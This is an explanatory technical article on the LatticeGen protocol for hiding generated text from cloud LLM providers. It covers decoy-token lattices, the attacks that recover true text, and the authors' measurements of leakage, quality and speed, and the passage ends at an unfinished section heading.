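# LatticeGen: Niloofar Mireshghallah and co-authors on hiding generated text from cloud LLM providers

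## What LatticeGen hides, and how client and server generate text together

LatticeGen is a protocol for generating text with a large language model on a cloud server without letting the server know which text was generated. A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Many of the strongest models need more computing power than their users own, or sit behind a paywall, so people use them over the internet. Without LatticeGen, the user sends a prompt, usually an instruction or the opening of a document, to the provider's server, which generates the whole answer and returns it. The server handles both texts in readable form, so the user cannot hide either one from the provider.

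In LatticeGen, the server still does most of the computation, but a program on the user's side, the client, picks every token of the answer. The client sends each token back to the server along with decoys, so the server can continue computing without learning which tokens belong to the user's text.

Most earlier privacy research on language software protected users' data during training, or the input to systems that classify and interpret text. In *LatticeGen*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that the generated text needs hiding too, because people act on it. A customer is likely to go to the restaurant the model suggests, a writer may take inspiration from its output, and an engineer or manager may adopt the approach it proposes. In such cases the answer can reveal more than the question. A request for somewhere to eat near the station reveals little, but if the model names one restaurant,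 the provider can infer where the user will probably be that evening.

The earlier workshop version of *LatticeGen* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to protect the answer as well as the prompt. Language models usually draw their words at random from many plausible ones, so the same prompt yields a different text each time. A provider who knows the prompt therefore still cannot reproduce the answer a particular user received.

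Homomorphic encryption already offered stricter protection in principle, because it lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but Zhang and colleagues thought it required too much computation for language models. A much lighter proposal from the same period replaces names in the prompt with placeholders and restores them in the answer, leaving all the other words legible. LatticeGen can disguise any token with far less computation than homomorphic encryption, but it offers no cryptographic guarantee.

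The paper has eight authors. Mengke Zhang of the University of California, San Diego, and Tianxing He of the University of Washington contributed equally and are listed first. Niloofar Mireshghallah is fifth and Yulia Tsvetkov last. According to Mireshghallah's curriculum vitae, she was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington from May 2023 to May 2025, with Tsvetkov as one of her two advisers. She appears in the published paper as Fatemehsadat; she explains on her website that she used to publish under her legal name, Fatemeh, and now goes by Niloofar. The group posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in September 2023 and presented a short version at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on efficient language processing. The final version appeared in June 2024 in the *Findings* volume of NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference. Compared with the earlier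 versions, it has a new input format for the model and a new way of training it.

### Why the client has to send decoys

Ordinary generation repeats two steps for every token. First, the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. Then simple software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Often it draws from only the most probable tokens, such as the top 50 in top-k sampling with k = 50. The first step takes far more computation than the second, which any laptop could do.

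In LatticeGen, the client sends the server N tokens for each position. One is the true token, which belongs to the user's text, and the other N − 1 are noise tokens. The resulting sequence is a lattice of width N, with N options at each position where normal text has one. The noise is needed because choosing the token on the client would not by itself hide anything. The model needs the chosen token to compute the next set of probabilities, so the client would have to send it straight back.

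The server thus has every true token in plain form. Only which of the N tokens at each position is the true one is hidden from the server, and all of LatticeGen's protection depends on keeping that hidden.

### What the server may do, and whom the user must trust

The server that Zhang and colleagues analyse runs the model as agreed during generation, but it saves every token and every set of probabilities and tries to decode the true text afterwards. They call this server "hypothetically malicious", though security researchers would normally call such an adversary honest but curious.

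The LatticeGen paper does not analyse a server that tampers with its replies. The client draws its tokens from whatever probabilities the server sends, so a dishonest server could make certain words likely after one candidate token and impossible after another, then infer from the client's next message which candidate each word had followed. The client has no way in the protocol to check that the probabilities came from an honest run of the model.

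The client has access to everything, including the prompt, the answer and the position of each true token. The authors picture it as a third-party program between user and server, so the user types a prompt and gets a text back as before. To address the worry that users would have to trust this program, they say its developers can publish the code, perhaps as a few Python scripts, for researchers and users to inspect. The user then only has to download it and choose some settings, including the seed for its random numbers.

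The provider shares the model's vocabulary with the client, but none of its weights or other parameters. It also gives up control over token sampling. LatticeGen acknowledges that this could make jailbreaking easier, meaning that users could get the model to write what the provider forbids. A provider that cannot tell which text the user received will also have trouble filtering it.

### One step of the protocol

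Suppose that N = 2, the user's real text so far is "The scientist works on challenging", and the client has built up the decoy "A girl stood there with". (The words come from a diagram in the workshop version by Zhang and colleagues.) At each position, the client has sent the two tokens to the server in random order.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True token | The | scientist | works | on | challenging |
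| Noise token | A | girl | stood | there | with |
| What the server receives | A, The | scientist, girl | stood, works | on, there | with, challenging |

To generate the sixth token in the 2024 version, the server adds the newest pair to its copy of the lattice and flattens the lattice into a single row, listing the options for position 1, then position 2, and so on. The row is a start-of-text marker followed by "A The scientist girl stood works on there with challenging". It is twice as long as the real text, and a lattice of width 3 would make it three times as long.

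The server adds a marker that prompts a prediction to the end of this row, followed by a tail, which is one possible exact sequence of the last G tokens. If G is 1, there are two possible tails, "challenging" and "with". The server runs the model on both and gets a set of next-word probabilities for each. If G is 2, the tails are "on challenging", "on with", "there challenging" and "there with". In general there are N^G tails, since each of the last G positions has N options. The server has to run the model on all of them and return all the results, because a client that requested only the result it needed would reveal the true tokens.

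The client can tell which tail is true, so it takes the probabilities for "challenging" (or for "on challenging", if G is 2) and draws the next true token from them, say "problems". It also generates a noise token, say "another", using a rule that determines how much the lattice actually hides. Then it shuffles the two tokens and sends them to the server, and the next step begins.

The client shuffles using random numbers that the server cannot predict. At each step, it sets the seed to the step number multiplied by a large prime that it keeps private. The client's code is public, so this prime is the only real secret, and anyone who obtained it could undo every shuffle. When the text is finished, both sides have the same lattice, but only the client knows the path through it.

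The lattice covers the prompt as well as the answer. For each step in the prompt, the client uses the next prompt token as the true token instead of sampling one. It still generates noise tokens, shuffles them with the true token and sends them all to the server. The server receives N tokens in an unknown order at each step, in both the prompt and the answer.

### Training a model to continue a lattice

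An ordinary language model would handle this input poorly because it learned from text in which each word follows from the words before it, unlike "A The scientist girl stood works". The provider therefore has to fine-tune the model first by continuing its training on examples in the new format.

Zhang and colleagues build these examples from a public collection of stories. For N = 2, they take one story as the true text and pick another at random as noise. They pair the two token by token, shuffle each pair and flatten the result. Then they choose eight random positions in the true story. At each position, the model receives the lattice up to that point together with the true tail. Training maximises the average log probability that the model gives to the true story's next token at those eight positions. Because the pairs are in random order, a token's position within its pair doesn't show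 which story it comes from, so the model has to use the tail to determine which story to continue. For a wider lattice, they use more stories as noise.

In the experiments, this training took only three passes through 10,000 stories on one graphics processor, for models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The server doesn't need to know how the client will later choose its noise. The noise used in training can differ from the client's, though how well they match affects the quality of the text. The 2023 version used synonyms as decoys in training; the authors later switched to whole stories because these work well with the noise scheme they recommend to clients.

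Each combination of N and G therefore needs its own fine-tuned model. Mireshghallah and her co-authors acknowledge that this wastes storage and leave a single model for all settings to future work. More importantly, LatticeGen can't be used with a service that only accepts and returns plain text. The provider has to train and host a special model and share its probabilities, so the protocol depends on active help from the party it guards against.

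### Exact nearby, blurred further back

We can see what the model loses by working from a lattice by comparing the probability it gives to a whole text with the probability an ordinary model gives. Here w is the true text, w_t is its token at position t, P_M is the ordinary model, and P_L is the model fine-tuned on lattices. A vertical bar means "given", and Σ_t means a sum over all positions.

```
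Ordinary:    log P_M(w) = Σ_t log P_M( w_t | w_0 ... w_(t-1) )

LatticeGen:  log P_L(w) ≈ Σ_t log P_L( w_t | lattice up to t-1,


with tail w_(t-G) ... w_(t-1) )
```

The second line is an approximation because it leaves out how the noise and the shuffling were generated. Otherwise, the two lines differ only in what each prediction is conditioned on. The ordinary model predicts each token from the complete, exact text before it, while the lattice model receives only the last G tokens exactly and each earlier position as a set of N options.

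In the example with G = 1, an ordinary model would predict "problems" from "The scientist works on challenging". The lattice model receives only "challenging" as certain and has to infer whether a scientist works or a girl stands from which words fit together. More noise tokens per position make that inference harder for both the model and an attacker, so a larger N hides the text better but lowers its quality. A larger G recovers some of the quality by making more of the latest tokens certain.

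Zhang and colleagues derive a lower limit from this. Even a model that ignored the blurred part would have the G exact tokens, so LatticeGen should do at least as well as a (G + 1)-gram model, an older kind of statistical model that predicts each token from the G tokens before it. This is sound as an argument about available information, but the limit is low. With G = 4, it corresponds to a model that uses only the previous four tokens, which can keep a phrase together but soon loses the subject of the sentence. Only measurement can show how far above that limit a fine-tuned model gets.

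Mireshghallah and co-authors do not recommend LatticeGen for tasks that demand consistency or factual accuracy, and they test it on creative writing. This limit fits poorly with their reasons for building it. A restaurant recommendation is useful only if the restaurant exists, and an engineer needs an approach that works. Of the people in their examples, only the writer clearly falls within the use they recommend.

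### What the design costs

Several of LatticeGen's overheads can be calculated from N and G. The table gives them for a 60-token answer, the maximum length in the paper's tests.

| | N = 2, G = 1 | N = 2, G = 4 | N = 3, G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible paths through the lattice | 2^60 | 2^60 | 3^60 |
| Tails per step | 2 | 16 | 81 |
| Token scores per step, top 50 only | 100 | 800 | 4,050 |
| Token scores for the whole answer | 6,000 | 48,000 | 243,000 |

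The first row's 2^60 possible paths, more than a billion billion, offer less protection than the same number of possible encryption keys would. All keys look equally plausible to someone guessing, but most paths through a lattice are gibberish, and the server has a model that can tell likely text from unlikely text.

The server's workload depends on the number of tails. The server can reuse its intermediate results from one step to the next, because the flattened lattice from each step forms the beginning of the next one. All tails in a step also share the same lattice, so the model can process them in parallel. But it has to process every tail, and their number grows exponentially with G. The authors give this as the main reason LatticeGen is slower than ordinary generation, by a factor of almost five at N = 2 and G = 4 on their hardware. They suggest that a future version might evaluate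 only a well-chosen selection of tails, which would have to include the true tail without revealing which one it is.

In the basic protocol, the server returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, once for each tail. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 16 tails, that is 512,000 numbers for each word of the answer. Zhang and colleagues reduce this traffic by having both sides agree on the sampling method beforehand. If the client only ever draws from the 50 most likely tokens, the server can send just those 50 for each tail, with their scores and their places in the vocabulary. This leaves the 800 or 4,050 scores per step shown in the table, which an ordinary internet connection can easily carry.

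Network delay is harder to reduce. An ordinary service takes the whole prompt in one message and can stream the answer without further input from the user. Under LatticeGen, the server needs the client's latest tokens to compute the next step, and the client needs the server's probabilities to choose those tokens, so each token requires a network round trip. The prompt must also be sent one token at a time, since the client may need the server's latest reply to choose its noise. A 30-token prompt and a 60-token answer therefore require 90 round trips, which add 4.5 seconds if each takes 50 milliseconds. The paper's experiments ran client and server on a single machine, so the reported timings don't include this delay.

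## How a server could guess the true text, and how noise is chosen to stop it

The client chooses decoys by a rule called the noise scheme, which affects how much of the true text the server can recover from the finished lattice. Zhang and colleagues devised one scheme, found an attack that broke it, and then devised a better one.

### How to score a guess

The simplest guess is a single path, with one token chosen at each position. Its true-ratio is the share of positions where the choice is right, so a guess that matches 45 of 60 true tokens has a true-ratio of 0.75.

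A low true-ratio doesn't always mean the text is hidden. If N = 2 and the server's guess is wrong at every position, the true-ratio is 0, but the server can read the whole text by taking the other token each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also score attacks that produce N candidate texts, which together use every token in the lattice exactly once. The max-true-ratio is the highest true-ratio among these candidates.

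No noise scheme can push the highest true-ratio among the N candidates below 1/N. Each true token belongs to exactly one candidate, so the true-ratios add up to 1 and average 1/N, and the highest can't be below the average.

The lowest possible max-true-ratio is therefore 1/2 for a lattice of width 2 and 1/3 for width 3. Random guessing scores slightly higher on average, because the measure counts only the candidate with the most true tokens. With a width of 2 and a 60-token text, a server that tossed a coin at each position would average about 0.55.

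Both ratios count only exact matches and give every token the same weight. A guess of "big" for "large" counts as a miss even though it reveals the meaning, and a restaurant's name counts no more than "the". The authors therefore also use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a model's internal representations of their words.

### Synonym noise falls to a single search

The first scheme uses near-synonyms as decoys. The client finds the tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) are closest to the true token's. It skips the nearest ten, which often differ from the true token only in something like capitalization, and picks one of the next five at random.

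The server can counter this by looking for the path to which its own model gives the highest probability. It scores each path with the earlier sum for log P_L(w), using the path's tokens in place of the true text. A 60-token lattice of width 2 has 2^60 paths, but the server doesn't have to check them all. With G = 1, each term in the sum depends on only two neighbouring tokens, so for each token at a position the server can keep the best path that ends there and discard the others before moving to the next position. That takes N² comparisons per position, or about 240 for the whole text. With G = 4 it takes fewer than 2,000. The server doesn't need to run the model again, because it saved the probabilities during generation. Zhang and colleagues call this the beam-search attack, after a standard method for finding likely sequences.

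Synonym noise does not protect the text from beam search. Suppose the true text contains "heavy rain fell" and the decoys are "weighty", "drizzle" and "dropped". Each decoy resembles the word it accompanies, but "weighty drizzle dropped" doesn't read naturally as a phrase. The true text is usually the only path that reads well from start to finish, and beam search recovered almost all of it in the authors' tests. Even when the search picks a decoy, the server gets a word of similar meaning.

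### Parallel noise falls to a repeated search

Decoys therefore have to form a plausible text of their own. In the parallel scheme, the client writes a second text alongside the true one and samples each noise token from the next-token probabilities given the previous noise tokens. The server's reply already includes these probabilities. The decoy in the earlier example, "A girl stood there with", is such a text. A lattice of width 3 needs two decoy texts.

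A decoy text as natural as the true one would outscore it only about half the time, so the client makes the decoy more predictable. It draws noise from the 5 most probable tokens and true tokens from the top 50. The decoy then usually has the higher probability, and beam search returns it instead of the true text.

But a guess that is wrong at every position is nearly as useful to the server as a correct one, because the server can rule out those tokens. In the repeated beam-search (RBS) attack, the server finds the most likely path, deletes its tokens from the lattice and searches again in what remains. With N tokens at each position, N − 1 searches leave one token per position, and these remaining tokens form the last candidate. When N = 2, the server searches only once. If that search removes the whole decoy text, the remaining tokens are exactly the user's text.

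### Mixing noise ties the two texts together

The only change in the scheme that Zhang and colleagues recommend is that the client sometimes draws a noise token as a continuation of the true text instead of the decoy text. It does this with a small probability, called the mix-ratio. If it draws the true token itself, it draws again.

A small example with N = 2, four positions and invented probabilities shows the effect. Every step along the true text has probability 0.2, every step along the decoy text 0.4, and every step from one text to the other 0.01. The first token counts as a step from the start marker. The middle column of the table gives the probabilities of four paths under parallel noise. In the last column, the client has sampled the third decoy token as a continuation of the true text, so the step from true to decoy at that position has probability 0.4 and the step from decoy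 to decoy only 0.01.

| Path | Parallel noise | Third decoy drawn from the true text |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true, true | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| decoy, decoy, decoy, decoy | **0.0256** | 0.00064 |
| true, true, decoy, decoy | 0.00016 | **0.0064** |
| decoy, decoy, true, true | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |

Under parallel noise, the server's search picks the all-decoy path first. Deleting that path leaves the full true text, so the max-true-ratio is 1. After the change, the search first picks true, true, decoy, decoy, and deleting that path leaves decoy, decoy, true, true. Half the tokens in each candidate are true, so the max-true-ratio is 1/2, the lowest possible value.

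The result depends on where the decoys branch from the true text. If the client had drawn the second decoy, rather than the third, from the true text, the winning sequence would have been true, decoy, decoy, decoy, and the leftovers would have contained three of the four true tokens.

It also depends on how often the client branches. A mix-ratio of 0 is parallel noise. At a mix-ratio of 1, every decoy continues the true text rather than another decoy, so the true text is again the only connected path, as it was with synonyms. The example's numbers suggest why the best value is low. Compared with the true text, a path that leaves it for a run of L decoys gains a factor of 2 in probability at each decoy (0.4 instead of 0.2) but loses a factor of 20 when it returns (0.01 instead of 0.2). The detour is more probable than the true text only if 2^L is greater than 20, which takes a run of at least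 five decoys. If the client branches too often, the runs of decoys are too short to mislead the search.

Zhang and colleagues chose their mix-ratios by trial, taking the values that gave the lowest max-true-ratio under the RBS attack on a development set of stories. For the answer they use 0.1 with OPT-1.3B and 0.05 with Llama 2 7B, which gives average decoy runs of 10 and 20 tokens. For the prompt they use 0.2. Other values might work better against a different attack.

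Even when mixing works as intended, the server gets runs of the true text. In the example, one candidate contains the first two true tokens in order, and the other contains the last two. In a longer text, a run of ten or twenty correct tokens can be a whole sentence.

### What the server knows about the decoys

RBS ranks paths only by how probable the text is. A real server would also know the sampling settings, which the paper gives, and the client's code if it is published, as the authors suggest. They tested only beam search and RBS, so the weaknesses described here are deduced from the sampling settings, and no experiment on LatticeGen shows how much they would help a server recover the true text.

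To begin with, the server could judge the leftovers along with the path. If it supposes that certain tokens are true, it must also suppose that the client chose all the others as noise, and it can calculate how likely the client was to do so. For N = 2, G = 1 and a mix-ratio of m, the combined score is:

```
score = Π_t  P( true_t | true_(t-1) )
             × [ m · P( noise_t | true_(t-1) )
                 + (1-m) · P( noise_t | noise_(t-1) ) ]
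```

Here Π_t means a product over all positions. The server can find the best division into true and noise tokens with the same step-by-step method as before, with almost no extra computation. In the worked example, RBS gives the winning half-true path four times the probability of the true text. With m = 0.1, the combined score cuts that ratio to about 1.2 to 1, so the half-true path still wins narrowly. This calculation doesn't yet use the difference between the two sampling rules.

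That difference can reveal the true token at some positions with certainty. If a client draws noise only from the top 5 tokens, then a token outside the top 5 of every distribution the server computed for that position must be the true one. The true path has to pass through that token, which makes the positions around it easier to decode.

In the answer, this exposes true tokens that the client drew from ranks 6 to 50. The prompt is more vulnerable because it consists of the user's own words, which can have any rank. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people choose words that a language model ranks low. Across fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and averaged over five open models, 25.0% of human-written tokens fell outside the model's top 5, and 8.1% fell outside the top 50. At the 25% rate, a 30-token prompt would contain seven or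 eight tokens outside the top 5. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, low-ranked tokens were disproportionately content words, which carry the subject of a text.

The 25% figure is only a rough guide to LatticeGen. Garcés Arias and colleagues gave the models exact text, whereas a lattice model works from a blurred version and would rank words differently. A token must also fall outside the top 5 for every tail, including those that end in decoys. With G = 4 there are 16 tails, and a common word such as "the" will often be in the top 5 for at least one of them, though an unusual surname probably won't be.

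Research on detecting machine-written text had already shown that ranks are informative. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) tested ways to separate human articles from generated ones, using 50 articles from each of six sources. The average probability of the words under GPT-2 gave an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, while the distribution of their ranks gave 0.87. RBS uses only probability. The comparison with RBS is loose because a server attacking a lattice has to classify single tokens, not whole articles.

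Keeping the sampling rule secret would not help for long. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes how an outsider can estimate sampling settings from a system's output. If someone repeatedly asks a model for a random capital letter and only ten different letters appear, the system is probably cutting off less likely tokens. A LatticeGen server has an easier task, because it computed the distributions itself. It would soon detect that in every pair, at least one token ranked in the top 5.

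The client could instead draw noise from the top 50 as well. Under parallel noise, the true answer and the decoy answer would then look statistically alike, and the server could only guess at random between them. But it would still know that the user had received one of two texts, and if it separated them correctly, the max-true-ratio would be 1. The user's own words in the prompt would also still stand out. Once the server had used them to identify the real prompt, it could follow that text to the end of the answer.

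Zhang and colleagues concede that stronger attacks than theirs may exist, such as inspection by a human. A person with two candidate texts, each half true, could notice where each story suddenly changes subject and swap the pieces back. An LLM provider could presumably have a model do this for many users at once.

### Optimal attacks on text sanitization

Text sanitization, another privacy method, shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing the sampling rule. The user's software replaces sensitive words with random substitutes before it uploads a document. It chooses the substitutes under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about the input. A parameter called ε sets the limit, and a larger ε means weaker protection.

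Earlier attacks on sanitized text were largely rules of thumb. One guessed the word whose embedding was closest to the substitute, and another, Inversion BERT, trained a model to turn substitutes back into originals. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derived the best possible guess instead. For a substitute y with surrounding text c, it is the original word x that maximises this product:

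```
P( y | x ) × P( x ) × P( c | x, y )
```

The attacker combines the sampling rule, which it knows, with how common each word is and how well the surrounding text fits it, then guesses the word most likely to be the true one. On average, no attacker with the same information can do better, because any other word is less likely to be right.

Tong and colleagues built a practical version that estimates the last two factors from 1,000 similar sentences. On a set of film reviews with ε = 4.0, its success rate was 46.4% higher than that of Inversion BERT. A simpler version that ignored the surrounding text was already 39.2% higher, so most of the gain came from the sampling rule and word frequencies. The full attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive tokens, close to the ceiling of 52.5%, which they could only approximate. The attack's advantage over the embedding rule shrank when ε was large,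 because both methods then tended to pick the same word.

These percentages can't be applied to LatticeGen. A sanitized document no longer contains the original word, so the attacker has to find it among many possibilities, while a LatticeGen server already has it among N tokens. Sanitization also draws each substitute independently, whereas LatticeGen's decoys depend on earlier tokens, and the best attack would have to weigh whole sequences. LatticeGen also has no parameter like ε that limits the leak in advance.

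The method carries over to LatticeGen because the server can know the client's noise rule, just as the attacker can know the sanitizer's rule. The combined score above is the same kind of calculation. Until someone runs such an attack on LatticeGen, the share of the text that RBS recovers is a minimum for what a server could learn.

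## What the experiments measured: leakage, text quality and speed

Zhang and colleagues measured how much text RBS recovers, and how the noise affects text quality and generation speed, by having two language models write short stories. The models, Meta's OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama 2 7B (2023), are now several generations old. The researchers chose small models because they had limited computing resources, and they call the work a proof of concept. They write that the protocol would work just as readily with larger models such as GPT-4, but they did not test this. A survey, *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024), describes how LatticeGen's user and server generate each token together, but nobody seems to have published a replication, so all the measurements come from the group that designed the protocol.

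The stories came from WritingPrompts, a public collection of stories written in response to short plot descriptions. The group trained on 10,000 stories, tuned the settings on another 200 and tested on 500. They also fine-tuned an ordinary version of each model on the same 10,000 stories, which makes the comparison between noisy and normal generation fair. The prompts average 29 tokens and the original stories 674, but the models wrote at most 60 tokens each time, so the test can't show whether a model keeps a long plot coherent when it has only a noisy version of the beginning.

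The client sampled true tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that favours the likelier tokens, with a small penalty for repeating words.

### How the authors scored quality

A larger model from the same family read each finished text and supplied the probabilities for two scores:

```
Perplexity = exp( - log P(text | prompt) / number of tokens )

PMI        = [ log P(text | prompt) - log P(text) ] / number of tokens
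```

The first line is the usual definition of perplexity for a text that follows a prompt. A perplexity of 20 means the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how probable the text is with and without the prompt. A story unrelated to its prompt gets a PMI near zero, even if it is fluent.

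OPT-2.7B scored the perplexity of the OPT stories, and Llama 2 13B scored that of the Llama 2 stories. Different models generally give the same text different perplexities, so the figures in the next table are only comparable within one model family, and the lower ones for Llama 2 are not evidence that it wrote better.

The table gives the results for mixing noise with tails of four tokens (G = 4). The single-search column shows the true-ratio of the first path that beam search finds. The last two columns show the best of the N candidate texts under RBS.

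| | Perplexity | PMI | True-ratio, single search | Max-true-ratio, RBS | BERTScore, RBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, no noise | 21.3 | .345 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OPT, N = 2 | 34.1 | .219 | .541 | .651 | .531 |
| OPT, N = 3 | 35.9 | .242 | .357 | .511 | .393 |
| Llama 2, no noise | 14.7 | .785 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, N = 2 | 22.4 | .670 | .499 | .713 | .618 |
| Llama 2, N = 3 | 27.0 | .648 | .360 | .565 | .410 |

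### How much of the text the attacks recovered

The other two noise schemes failed in the ways their designs suggest. With synonym decoys, a single search recovered between 98.5% and 99.5% of the true tokens, depending on the model and the width, and RBS did not improve on that. With parallel noise, a single search returned mostly decoy text, and only 11% to 17% of its tokens were true. RBS then recovered most of the real text from the remaining tokens. At N = 2, its best candidate contained 84% of the true tokens for OPT (BERTScore .784) and 87% for Llama 2 (.811). At N = 3, it contained 75% for both, with BERTScores of .676 for OPT and .672 for Llama 2.

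Mixing noise brought the RBS figures down to those in the table. For Llama 2 at N = 2, the first path is 49.9% true on average, while the better of the two candidates is 71.3% true. These averages differ because the first path contains most of the true tokens in some stories and the leftovers contain most of them in others. On average, a story's true tokens split about 71 to 29 between the candidates, and the server isn't told which candidate has the larger share.

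A wider lattice lowers the score, but it also lowers the score for random guessing. On a 60-token text, random guessing averages a max-true-ratio of about 0.55 at N = 2 and 0.40 at N = 3. RBS beats chance by about 0.10 for OPT and 0.16 for Llama 2 at N = 2, and by slightly more at N = 3. The third token per position therefore gives the server more candidates without reducing RBS's advantage over chance.

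Llama 2 leaked more than OPT at both widths. A better language model might be better at distinguishing true text from decoys, in which case current models would leak even more. Two models are too few to establish that, especially since the authors used a different mix-ratio for each.

### What the noise did to the stories

At N = 2, perplexity was 60% higher for OPT and 52% higher for Llama 2 than for the same model without noise. At N = 3, the increases were 69% and 84%. PMI fell by about a third for OPT and about a sixth for Llama 2. OPT's PMI was slightly higher at N = 3 than at N = 2, probably by chance, since the extra noise gives the model no new information about the prompt. The results table has no error ranges to check this against.

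The choice of noise scheme made little difference to quality. For OPT at N = 2, perplexity was 37.6 with synonyms, 33.9 with parallel noise and 34.1 with mixing. Most of the loss therefore comes from using the lattice itself, and a client barely improves quality by choosing a weaker scheme.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a baseline without the lattice, in which the client picks a true token as usual but sends the server only a synonym, so the true token never leaves the user's machine. They fine-tuned OPT to predict the true text from a history made of synonyms. Perplexity rose to 229.6 and PMI fell to .058, so the stories had almost nothing to do with their prompts. When only half the tokens were replaced, perplexity was still 199.6. They conclude that the server has to receive the true tokens in some form to produce good text. The gap is large enough to support that for synonym noise,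 but the comparison is loose because the 229.6 figure was apparently carried over from earlier experiments. The 2023 version reports the same perplexity to the last digit, 229.616, but there the ordinary model had a perplexity of 28.4 instead of 21.3.

One pair of stories in the paper illustrates the lower scores. In the prompt, aliens ask for a single human to plead for humanity's survival, and a worldwide lottery picks you. In the ordinary model's story, the narrator breaks into a cold sweat as the name comes out of a big bowl. LatticeGen's story has aliens and some dialogue but no lottery. In one sentence, the aliens arrive "to save us from our own destruction, but to watch over us", which seems to be missing a "not".

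A single pair is weak evidence, but such slips would be expected from a model with a blurred history. The authors advise against relying on LatticeGen for consistency or factual accuracy. Neither perplexity nor PMI measures these, so a fluent story that contradicts itself can score well on both metrics.

### How much slower generation became

The authors timed OPT on a single A40, a data-centre graphics processor. With four-token tails, LatticeGen took 4.76 times as long per token as ordinary generation at N = 2, and 25.53 times as long at N = 3. An answer that ordinarily takes 4 seconds would therefore take about 19 seconds at N = 2 and about 102 seconds at N = 3.

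Going from N = 2 to N = 3 raised both the number of tails (from 16 to 81) and the slowdown roughly fivefold, so the processor evidently gained little at that point from handling tails in parallel. Zhang and colleagues expect a smaller slowdown on more powerful servers. That is plausible for the waiting time, but the provider would still have to do all the extra computation, which someone would have to pay for.

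Shorter tails slow generation much less. In the 2023 version, on an older V100 processor, one-token tails slowed generation by a factor of 1.44 at N = 2 and 2.04 at N = 3. Two-token tails slowed it by factors of 2.08 and 3.04. Those tests used the earlier input format, so they only roughly indicate how much short tails would slow generation in the final one. None of the timings includes network delay.

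### Better text and more leakage than in 2023

The final version produced much better text than the workshop version by Zhang and colleagues, but leaked more. The table compares them for OPT with mixing noise at N = 2.

| | Perplexity without noise | Perplexity with LatticeGen | PMI | Max-true-ratio, RBS | BERTScore, RBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, G = 1 | 28.4 | 73.3 | .190 | .590 | .411 |
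| 2023, G = 2 | 28.4 | 64.5 | .232 | .601 | .449 |
| 2024, G = 4 | 21.3 | 34.1 | .219 | .651 | .531 |

Four exact tokens help the model continue the true text, and they also give the server sharper probabilities to search with. But the longer tail may not account for all of either change, because the authors also changed their sampling settings between the versions. The perplexity of the ordinary model, which has no tails or decoys, fell by a quarter, so the raw drop in LatticeGen's perplexity from 64.5 to 34.1 overstates the improvement. LatticeGen's perplexity was 2.3 times the ordinary model's in 2023 and 1.6 times in 2024.

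The new training data probably helped too. In 2023, when the authors trained the model on synonym decoys, one-token tails gave a perplexity of 33.2 if the client also used synonyms and 73.3 if it used mixing noise. After they switched to whole stories in 2024, mixing noise did slightly better than synonyms. They did not test the changes one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the extra leakage comes from the longer tail.

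### Whether more than half of the meaning stays hidden

The abstract of the final paper states that more than 50% of the meaning, as measured by BERTScore, remains hidden under strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues calculate these percentages by treating a BERTScore of .40 as 40% of the meaning recovered and 60% hidden. By that measure, their main results at N = 2 leave 47% hidden for OPT and 38% for Llama 2, so the claim fails for both models. It holds at N = 3, where 61% and 59% remain hidden. With four-token tails, a user who wants more than half the meaning hidden therefore needs N = 3, which brings the 25-fold slowdown measured on OPT.

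The claim about N = 2 is more cautious in the body of the paper, which gives approximate upper figures of 65% for the max-true-ratio and 55% for BERTScore and concludes that around half of the meaning is hidden. This fits the OPT results reasonably well, but the Llama 2 results are higher on both measures, at 71% and 62%.

The claim made more sense in 2023, when it appeared in the workshop abstract. That year's results with mixing noise supported it at both widths, with BERTScores from .252 to .449. The final abstract kept the claim even though the N = 2 scores had risen above .5 in the new experiments. Shorter tails might bring those scores back below .5 and take less time, but the main 2024 results report leakage only for G = 4.

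### Why BERTScore is not a percentage of meaning

Reading the score as a share of meaning is doubtful. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure to rank systems for translation and image captioning. (The lead author, Tianyi Zhang, is not the Zhang of LatticeGen.) The measure pairs each token in one text with the token in the other whose internal representation is most similar, then averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages.

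In theory the score can range from −1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated sentences score fairly high. The 2019 paper therefore offers a rescaled version, which replaces each score R with (R − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score over a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5, so a reader could think the same match preserved 90% or 50% of the meaning, depending on which version was reported. The designers say that rescaling is meant only to make the numbers easier to read. LatticeGen's scores go down to about .15, so they are probably rescaled. A score of .5 would then put a candidate text halfway between a random sentence and a perfect match, but it would not mean that the text revealed half of what the user wrote.

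Like the true-ratio, the average does not account for which words the user most wants to hide. An attacker who recovers only the name of a recommended restaurant scores much lower than one who recovers everything except the name, even if the name is what the user most wants to hide.

Some of LatticeGen's authors knew that such measures have weaknesses. Tianxing He, Tianle Wang and Yulia Tsvetkov had worked on *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which tested measures of this type by planting errors in texts and checking whether the scores dropped accordingly. BERTScore did poorly on truncated summaries. An attacker's candidate is also missing pieces of the true text, so its scores may be unreliable in a similar way, but the tests did not cover that case.

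### How a story can survive in two pieces

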